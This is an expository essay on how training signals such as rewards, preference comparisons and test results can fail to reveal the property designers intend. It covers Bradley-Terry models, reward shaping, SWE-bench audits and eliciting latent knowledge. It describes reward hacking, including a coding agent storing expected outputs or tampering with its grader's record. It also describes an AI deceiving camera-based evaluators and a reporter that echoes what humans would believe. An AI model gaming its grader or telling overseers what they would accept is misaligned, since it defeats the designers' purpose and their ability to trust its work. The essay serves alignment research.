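# Whether training signals reveal the properties that designers care about

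## What training signals are and what designers want from them

A training signal is any reward, label, rating or test result that developers use to change a machine-learning system during training. Developers choose signals that favour a property they care about, such as the correctness of a program or the honesty of an answer. That property is often hard to measure directly. For example, nobody can check a large program against every input it might receive, but a computer can run a few hundred tests in seconds, so developers use the test results as the signal.

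Substituting a training signal for the intended property usually works well enough to be useful. But a signal can agree with the intended property in almost every training case and agree equally well with several other properties, and the system receives only the signal during training. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have used theorems and experiments to study what a system learns in this situation and how anyone could find out.

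### Policies, rewards and evaluators

Today's AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main stages of training. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, images or audio, which gives it broad knowledge, and then refine it in post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score, called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well.

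Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, it settles on a sensible rule, such as switching the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. The designer presumably wanted a comfortable room, but the reward depends only on the temperature.

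For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is normally the whole response, which gets a single score. The evaluator is the person, program or model that produces the score.

### The signals now in use

Labels are the simplest kind of training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply good responses to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them word by word. People can also label what the model itself wrote. Developers of mathematical systems have labelled whole solutions as right or wrong, and have also labelled each step of the reasoning. Lambert notes that a model that learns to grade from final answers alone gets no information about errors in the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as a good one.

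Many qualities, such as tone or harmlessness, have no single right answer to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives this as the main reason for using human comparisons, and takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was correct as of its last update, and advised the user to check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer, which was more current but also longer and more cautious. The comparison used in training records only which answer the user preferred.

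Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human preferences and use its predictions as scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. For InstructGPT, the model that established the method, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts, then used it to score the policy's responses to a set of 31,000 prompts.

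Language models can also stand in for human raters. Lambert reproduces a widely copied instruction for such a judge. The judge should weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the length and order of the answers, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Developers discard the explanation when they turn these verdicts into preference data.

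The newest signals in wide use are automatic checks, or "verifiable rewards". For a mathematics problem, the evaluator compares the model's final answer with a known one, and for a programming task it runs tests on the code. Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models, used these rewards in a small final training stage with roughly 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made them central to training its reasoning model R1, and added preference-based reward models at the end for general requests. Automatic checks are more objective than a rater's opinion, but they still make mistakes. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which extends verifiable rewards to subjects beyond mathematics and code, notes that a checker may fail to extract the answer from the response or to match it with the reference.

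### How a score changes a model

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some version of the policy gradient. In its basic form the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward for that action, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward over a batch of attempts. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make the action more probable. The factor $r - b$ sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether to move towards the action or away from it.

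Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two match the reference answer. If correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average as a baseline gives each correct attempt a weight of +0.75 in the update, which makes it more likely, and each wrong attempt a weight of −0.25, which makes it less likely. The baseline makes training less noisy, and it does not change the average direction of the update as long as it does not depend on the action.

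The derivation explains why the method accepts rewards from almost any source. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is a sum over possible courses of events, each with its probability multiplied by its reward. A change in the weights alters the probabilities. It does not alter the reward that a given course of events would earn. So the calculus applies to the probabilities alone, and the reward sits outside as a plain multiplier:

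$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the total reward of one course of events, and $p_\theta$ is the probability of that course of events. The part of $p_\theta$ that comes from the environment doesn't depend on the weights either, so it drops out and leaves only the policy's choices. The calculation doesn't require a formula for the reward or any account of how the evaluator arrived at it, so either a human rater or a test suite can supply $R$.

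Common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO refine this update. According to Lambert, they differ mainly in how they estimate whether an output was better than average and how they limit the size of each step. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty).

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A comparison has no number attached, so a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Given a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets the probability that a rater prefers the first to

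$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers train the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the recorded comparisons. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training moves the scores into line with people's choices.

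The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. They also point out that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, comparisons determine only the combinations of weights that affect the score differences in the data. If accuracy and caution always rose together by the same amount in the recorded pairs, as they might if every pair resembled the South African example, the data would determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. A reward model that scored only caution would therefore fit the data as well as one that scored only accuracy.

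The policy gradient takes in a number and the Bradley–Terry rule takes in a choice, but neither formula contains the designer's reason for that score or choice. In ordinary RLHF, for example, a preference means that the rater liked one behaviour better than another. *RENEW* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry framework from RLHF to a model of how an environment behaves, and uses preferences to make that model's predictions more realistic. The data have the same form in both cases, and only the intentions of the people involved differ.

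In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use terms from linguistics to argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. It gets its meaning from the preference ordering that the rewards as a whole represent, and very different sets of numbers can represent the same ordering. This seems right to me as an account of what rewards are for, though the update rule doesn't use that ordering.

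### The designer and the learner

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed a well-known theoretical defence of expressing goals as rewards. His reward hypothesis is that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which this holds. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories, and ask when a reward that depends only on the latest step can represent that ordering.

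Their answer is that it can exactly when the ordering satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of rational choice due to von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Any two options are comparable.
- Preferences do not run in circles.
- A preference between two options survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.
- For any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

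The fifth, which is new, concerns time. Under it, adding the same step to the start of two histories can weaken the preference between them by some factor but cannot otherwise change it.

Some ordinary goals violate these axioms. For example, a designer may want a system to be as fast as possible on average while keeping its average safety score above a fixed minimum. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals like this can violate the third and fourth axioms, and when they do, no single reward of the required kind captures them.

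The simplest version of the theorem concerns an agent with goals of its own. In practice, the preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the learning. Bowling and colleagues also cover this case, which they call "objective goals". The designer has her own observations, which may include things the agent never sees. She has preferences over histories of those observations and sends the agent rewards that reflect them. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, there is still a reward under which the agent's possible policies rank exactly as she ranks them.

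This guarantee covers only whether a suitable reward exists, not what an agent will learn from the rewards it receives in training. It also applies only to goals defined over what the designer observes. Such a goal cannot include a feature of the outcome that doesn't affect her observations, however much she cares about it.

### A coding agent and its grader

The gap between designer and learner is easiest to see in a concrete case. A coding agent is a language model that receives a description of a task and writes a program to carry it out. A grader, itself a program, runs a set of tests on the submission and writes down the results. The agent gets reward 1 when the grader records that all tests passed, and reward 0 otherwise. The designer wants software that does what the description asks. At least three properties could be what earns the reward:

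- the program is correct;
- the tests pass;
- the grader records a pass.

Ordinarily, a correct program passes its tests and the grader records the pass. But a program that merely stores the expected outputs for the tested inputs also passes, though it is useless for any other input. A program that tampers with the grader's record might be rewarded even though it failed the tests. In either case, the policy gradient uses the same reward as for a correct program, $r = 1$, and makes the model more likely to produce that submission again.

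A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of the intended property. Passing tests is a proxy for correctness, and a reward model's score is a proxy for what people would prefer, or for whatever those preferences are meant to indicate. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

Reward hacking means getting a high training signal in a way that defeats the signal's purpose, as the program with stored outputs does. It can also happen with learned reward models. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without really improving, which is one reason developers add the KL penalty.

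Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters later. For example, a coding agent trained on small exercises with thorough tests may later work on a large project with very few tests, where a program can easily pass them all and still be wrong.

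## Tracking a purpose and revealing a property

A designer who trains a coding agent on test results can ask how often the reward agrees with correctness, and whether any other property would have produced the same rewards. Even when the reward agrees with correctness very often, other properties may explain the rewards just as well.

### Two relations between a signal and a property

Let $D$ be a set of cases, for example all the programs that an agent submits during training. For each case $x$, write $s(x)$ for the signal and $p(x)$ for the intended property, and let both take the value 1 or 0. The signal tracks the property over $D$ to the extent that the two agree:

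$$\text{tracking rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases in } D \text{ where } s(x) = p(x)}{\text{number of cases in } D}$$

Tracking is a relation between a training signal and a single property. How often the two agree depends on the cases, so the rate of agreement can fall when a coding agent moves from small exercises to large projects.

Let $H$ be the set of properties that could, as far as the learner knows, have produced the signal. The signal reveals $p$ over $D$ if $p$ is the only member of $H$ that fits it. Real signals contain mistakes, so fit has to be a matter of degree. The signal then reveals $p$ if $p$ makes the observed signals far more probable than any other member of $H$ does.

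A signal can therefore track $p$ perfectly without revealing it. If another property $q$ has the same value as $p$ in every case in $D$, a signal that always agrees with $p$ also always agrees with $q$. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every label in the training set is right, so predicting the truth is an optimal policy on this data, but so is predicting what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot, and the training set contains no such code.

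Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity (here, goal ambiguity). A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if they have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. The condition is strict. If a coding agent can earn full marks by storing the expected outputs, then doing so is optimal for "pass the tests" but not for "write a correct program", so the two objectives are not ambiguous in this sense. The designer still has a problem, because the stored outputs earn as much reward as a correct program.

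The definition starts from the training objective, whereas *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) starts from the trained agent. The paper defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in the training situations were the best available. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which every training level had a coin at the far end, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" belong to the set. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

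The agent in CoinRun received its reward for reaching the coin, as the designers intended, so the reward tracked their purpose perfectly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this kind of failure from a badly specified reward because it can happen even when the specification is perfect.

### A thousand graded programs

When a reward tracks its purpose imperfectly, the evidence can favour the wrong property. Suppose that a coding agent submits 1,000 programs. The reward matches both the test results and the grader's record every time, but it matches correctness in only 990 cases, because ten faulty programs passed the tests.

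An ideal Bayesian learner would treat these rewards as evidence about what produced them. It would start with prior odds between two explanations and multiply them by the ratio of the data's probabilities under those explanations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed something similar for whole reward functions, treating them merely as observations about what the designer wants.

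"The reward follows correctness exactly" is already out, since ten cases contradict it. The learner can still consider "the reward follows correctness with 1% error". This explanation gives each of the 990 agreements a probability of 0.99 and each of the ten disagreements a probability of 0.01, so the whole record of rewards has the probability

$$0.99^{990} \times 0.01^{10} \approx e^{-56} \approx 5 \times 10^{-25}$$

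"The reward follows the tests" gives the same record a probability of 1.

| Explanation of the reward | Cases it fits | Probability of the 1,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, with 1% error | 990 | about $5 \times 10^{-25}$ |
| The tests pass | 1,000 | 1 |
| The grader records a pass | 1,000 | 1 |

So a signal that tracks the designer's purpose 99% of the time favours the proxy by about $2 \times 10^{24}$ to 1. The ten disagreements account for a factor of $10^{20}$, and allowing for errors in the other 990 cases multiplies this by about 20,000. A learner that started with odds of a million to 1 for correctness over the tests would end with odds of $2 \times 10^{18}$ to 1 for the tests.

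The assumed error rate makes little difference. A learner that considers every error rate for the grader from 0 to 100% equally likely under either explanation still favours the tests, by about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ to 1.

The rewards provide no evidence for choosing between the tests and the grader's record. If the learner initially assigned the tests ten times the probability of the record, the ratio is still ten to one after 1,000 programs and would be after a million.

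Now suppose the designer improves the tests until they catch all ten faulty programs. Tracking rises to 100%, and the rewards are no longer evidence against correctness. But all three properties now fit every case, so the rewards aren't evidence for correctness either, and the learner is back to its prior odds.

A signal with more mistakes can be more revealing, because the pattern of the mistakes can matter more than their number. Imagine that an expert reviews the original 1,000 programs and gets one in ten wrong, at random. On the ten programs where correctness and the tests disagree, she is right about nine. Her verdicts therefore favour "correctness with 10% error" over "the tests with 10% error" by $9^8$, or about 43 million to 1. Her own opinion would fit all 1,000 verdicts, but a learner couldn't predict her mistakes from the programs, because they are random. The original grader's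 mistakes are entirely predictable from the tests.

Friedl and colleagues prove a result along these lines for agents that answer questions. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, then every agent that performs optimally under all shifts in its environment will give the answers the evaluator would accept, even where it has reason to think them false. (They also have a theorem about evaluators that make no mistakes in training.)

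These odds describe an ideal Bayesian learner, not a neural network. A network trained by policy gradient does not list explanations or compute their probabilities. How its training carries over to new tasks depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some generalisations over others. Ten undeserved rewards in a thousand might have little effect on the weights, especially if the ten programs have nothing in common that the network can detect. The calculation measures what a learner has reason to believe given the rewards. It doesn't predict that the network will aim to pass tests, but the designer also can't cite the 99% as evidence that the network will aim for correctness.

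### How well real graders track correctness

The best public evidence on whether a 1% error rate is realistic comes from benchmarks for coding agents. Their graders produce evaluation scores, not training signals, but like training graders, they use automatic tests to decide whether a program is right.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, but never the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works. Three expert engineers reviewed each task before it entered the set, so one would expect these tests to be better than most.

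OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the tasks, 27.6% of the set. At least six engineers examined each one. They found material faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of implementation that a correct program need not share.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.
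- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Another task comes from a fix for three separate faults in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three faults, although the description mentions only one.

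OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Such a selection will contain a high share of tasks with broken tests, so the 59.4% should not be applied to the whole benchmark. It still implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, even if every task outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed".

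Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's published release notes. A program that did exactly what the description specified would have failed, so a pass on a task like this indicates that the model knew what the tests required.

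OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer study. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which was that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Teams of five engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

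The most worrying fault in a training signal is probably tests that check too little, because they let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. This large disagreement suggests that the fault is hard to find even for people looking for it. Overly strict tests are easier to notice, since good programs keep failing them.

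These percentages are not tracking rates. A task with weak tests still passes every good program and fails many bad ones, so "30% broken" does not mean that the grader is wrong 30% of the time. The audits also don't cover the private test suites that developers use in training, which could be better or worse. But mistakes like the `get_annotation` one are highly systematic, because the test fails every program that lacks one particular name. They resemble the mistakes in the 1,000-program example much more than those of a tired expert.

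### Ambiguity that does no harm

Many rival explanations are harmless because they would lead to the same behaviour everywhere. The oldest general result of this kind concerns reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise get no feedback until the end of a task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a particular recipe for the extra reward. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, its reward becomes

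$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a coding agent, $\Phi$ might be the number of tests that currently pass. The agent then gains roughly one point when it gets a test to pass and loses roughly one point if it breaks that test again.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over a whole episode, discounting each step in the usual way:

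$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The final term vanishes too, because $\Phi$ is zero in states that end the episode, and discounting shrinks the term to zero in an episode that never ends. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. It depends on the starting state, not the agent's actions, so the best policy under the original reward is still the best under the new one.

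*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains the converse result that any change to the reward, other than adding rewards based on a potential function or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen (2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a well-known failure. A simulated bicycle received extra reward for getting closer to its destination and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. With a potential function, each circle would have earned no net extra reward.

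Two reward functions that differ only by a potential-based shaping term can give very different rewards at every step, but they have the same optimal policies. Watching an optimal agent therefore can't show which one its designer used, and the designer doesn't need to tell them apart. She does need to distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end of the level", because those goals require different behavior when the coin is somewhere else.

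Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this distinction into a general test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would generate, with no limit on quantity, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if

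$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. In words, whenever the data cannot separate two rewards, the difference between them must not matter to the result.

They then worked out what several kinds of data leave open. An episode here is one complete run from a starting state.

| Data generated by the true reward | What unlimited data still leave open |
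|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| The exact total reward of each complete episode | Potential shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at every starting state, and rewards for steps that no episode can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between complete episodes | The same, except that $\Phi$ may have any one value shared by all starting states |
| The full policy of an expert who mostly picks better actions, with errors of a known form | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
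| The full policy of a perfect expert | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

The noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry rule, with total reward as the score. The noise is useful because it reveals how much better one option is than another. If a rater prefers one option 73% of the time and another 88% of the time over the same alternative, the first scores one point higher than the alternative and the second scores two points higher. A rater who never made mistakes would pick each of them over the alternative 100% of the time, which would reveal only that both score higher.

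Knowing how three outcomes rank doesn't tell an agent whether to choose the middle one for certain or an even chance of the best or the worst. Accordingly, Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons may fail to determine the best policy in environments that involve chance.

Apart from that case, their results are mostly reassuring for a single fixed environment, where the gaps left by most of these kinds of data do not affect which policy is best.

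This changes when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot's usual road is clear half the time and flooded half the time. The true reward for setting out on the road is 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is flooded, and a rival reward function swaps these values. Under both, the road is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot chooses it over a detour worth 0.3. Then the robot moves to a drier region where the road is clear 90% of the time. The road is now worth 0.9 under the true reward but only 0.1 under the rival, which leads the robot to take the detour.

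Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If the data determine only the average reward of each action in the training environment, the learned reward could give an action any average value in a new environment where that action's outcomes have different probabilities. The theorem depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. Simpler reward functions avoid this particular problem.

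Whether ambiguity is harmful therefore depends on where the system will operate. If a coding agent works in a sealed environment where it cannot edit the grader's record, the goals "make the tests pass" and "make the grader record a pass" lead it to write the same programs. If it later gets permission to edit the record, the two goals lead to different actions, even though its training has not changed.

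*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes much the same distinction for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ambiguity is representational if the candidate rewards are merely different ways of writing the same preferences, and experimental if they would call for different behaviour in some situation. An observer can remove experimental ambiguity by watching the agent in more environments. If the observer can choose any environment, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. That is a generous assumption, and the paper acknowledges that such a learner is very powerful.

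For training signals, these theorems describe only how much can be learned from the data about the reward function that generated them. If a test suite generated the data, then recovering the reward function perfectly yields a reward for passing tests. Skalse and colleagues state that their results depend on the data being produced in the way the learning method assumes, and they doubt that real data ever fully meet this condition.

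### Whether this is only the problem of induction

A sceptic might say that none of this is specific to training signals. Any finite set of observations fits countless generalisations, yet people and machines still learn.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) uses the example to make the sceptic's point that the data and hypotheses alone do not force a machine learner to choose green.

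The sceptic is right about the logic. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on unseen cases, averaged over every way those cases could turn out. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes from this that learning has no universal justification, and that each inference depends on an assumption specific to the problem. Training with rewards likewise depends on the assumption that the system will generalise from rewarded cases according to the property the designer had in mind.

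But the rivals in the coding example are unlike grue. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, discusses several proposals about what is wrong with the predicate, including that it refers to a particular time, has a suspect definition, and picks out an unnatural property. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) similarly describes such concepts as defined "against the grain of the world". These complaints give a learner some reason to ignore grue, but no reason to ignore "the program passes its tests", which mentions no date, takes a few words to define, actually causes the reward, and is, if anything, simpler than correctness.

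Networks also may not favor the properties that people consider natural. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's puzzle with the finding that image-recognition networks rely partly on features that people find incomprehensible. Some of those features may help with prediction, so a network might easily learn a property that looks contrived to a person.

A more practical reply to the sceptic is that people normally catch bad generalisations by testing the learner on cases they held out of training. A network that has memorised its training photographs does badly on new ones, and anyone who believes that emeralds are grue can test the belief by looking at one after the date has passed.

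With a training signal, the same evaluator usually scores both the training cases and the held-out cases. Suppose a designer compares two models that predict whether programs are correct, scoring them on 1,000 new programs with the original test suite, which again agrees with correctness 99% of the time. A model that predicts correctness perfectly scores 99%, while one that predicts the test results perfectly scores 100%. The designer would therefore rank the models in the wrong order, and a larger held-out set would only increase the designer's confidence in that ranking.

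*Methodological Blind Spots* gives the example of police forces, which may use arrest records to predict where crimes will occur. A model that has learned where officers make arrests will predict next month's arrest records very well, even if it has not learned where crimes happen.

I think this reply is correct but easy to overstate. It depends on the designer using the same evaluator twice, which she often doesn't have to do. She could pay experts to spend a day on each of 50 programs and compare the two models on those. If the experts are reliable, the remaining difficulty is the ordinary one of generalising from the 50 programs to the rest.

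She could also train on several different proxies in the hope that no single unwanted property fits them all. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) provides a framework for studying this, called Aligned-PAC learning. Ordinary learning theory concerns how many examples a learner must see to do well on further examples under one fixed measure of success. Aligned-PAC learning concerns how many proxies it must see to do well on a broader family of proxies. Any guarantee still depends on how that family represents the designer's objective and on assumptions that connect the observed proxies to the unobserved ones. So the sceptic's problem about emeralds also applies to proxies. Using several proxies can still help the designer, as long as at least one of them disagrees with the test suite about some faulty program. If no evaluator available to her can detect the fault, every proxy she can build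 will wrongly pass that program.

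## Properties that the evaluator cannot observe

Many properties that designers care about are latent variables, which means that whoever produces the training signal cannot observe them directly. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer cannot see whether the chatbot has better information than it gave, and a user who asks an assistant to install software often sees only the log.

### Why a signal cannot depend directly on a hidden fact

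An evaluator can only work from what it observes. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $o(w)$ what the evaluator observes of it, and $a$ the system's answer. The signal is then some function

$$s = f(o(w), a)$$

If two states $w_1$ and $w_2$ look the same to the evaluator, then $o(w_1) = o(w_2)$ and any given answer receives the same signal in both. No choice of $f$ can reward "yes" in the first state and "no" in the second.

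Friedl and colleagues define training so that the reward can take as inputs only variables the developers observe. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same reports, which don't record sunshine. Sunshine affects the temperature, so the developers can guess whether the sun was shining and reward answers that match their guess. The reward then depends on sunshine only through the guess. If the guess happens to be right on every training day, the reward tracks sunshine perfectly, even though nobody observed it.

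Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A variable can also be latent for someone who has all the relevant data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator, who can't interpret them and so doesn't know the shapes of the objects around the drone. Developers can reduce the number of latent variables with better instruments, as in Neptune's case, or better analysis, as in the drone's, but they are unlikely to eliminate them all.

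### The pointers problem

People also care about things they will never observe. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures include a news report of mass graves, she ranks that world low. Otherwise she doesn't notice the genocide and ranks the world like any other. Her rankings therefore fit "she objects to news of genocide" better than "she objects to genocide".

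What she wants is for the killing not to happen, whether or not she hears of it. Wentworth models such a person as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid a\right]$$

where $X$ stands for the variables in her own model of the world and $u$ for how much she values each way they could turn out. Most of these variables are things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which she infers from what she sees and hears. The function $u$ applies to their true values, but her choices depend only on her expectation, and so on her estimates. Her behaviour can't show how much she values the happiness of strangers whom she will never affect, though she may value it a great deal.

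Wentworth argues that having the evaluator rank descriptions of the AI's possible actions, rather than the pictures, works only if her model of the world is accurate enough for her to predict all the consequences correctly. The actions must also fit into her model, and genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

The harder half of the problem is that the variables in $X$ belong to a person's model and may not correspond to anything outside it. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her. If the AI adopts her model, it will make bad predictions, but a better model may have no variable for the thing she values. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to find which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the variables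 in a person's model, and to define what "correspond" means here.

He doesn't think it is hopeless. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells an observer something about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to recognise the pattern. Program correctness is probably more like trees than ghosts, at least when the task has a clear specification. Concepts such as fairness or wellbeing could be harder to match because people disagree about what these concepts refer to.

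### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a hypothetical case in which the hidden fact is easy to describe. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor receives the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge whether that video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

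Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake, and its video would look as good as that of a plan that protected the diamond. Extra cameras would help against simple tricks, but the search would then favour any plan that could fool all of them.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor must in some sense contain the missing information, because it can't predict what a hacked camera will show without representing the hack. They propose adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training such a reporter to answer honestly when people cannot check the answer.

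The natural way to begin is with easy cases. A weaker AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people label the answers with confidence. The hope is that the reporter will go on answering honestly in the hard cases. To see how it might not, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. At least two reporters would then do perfectly in training:

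- The direct translator takes the predictor's conclusions about what is happening and converts them into human terms. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, for instance, and the translator would look up which point holds the diamond and report "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

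In the easy cases a person's conclusions are right, so the human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ once the plans become good enough to fool people. The human simulator is in one sense the more accurate model of the training data, because people produced the labels by looking at the videos. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets a lower training loss than the direct translator.

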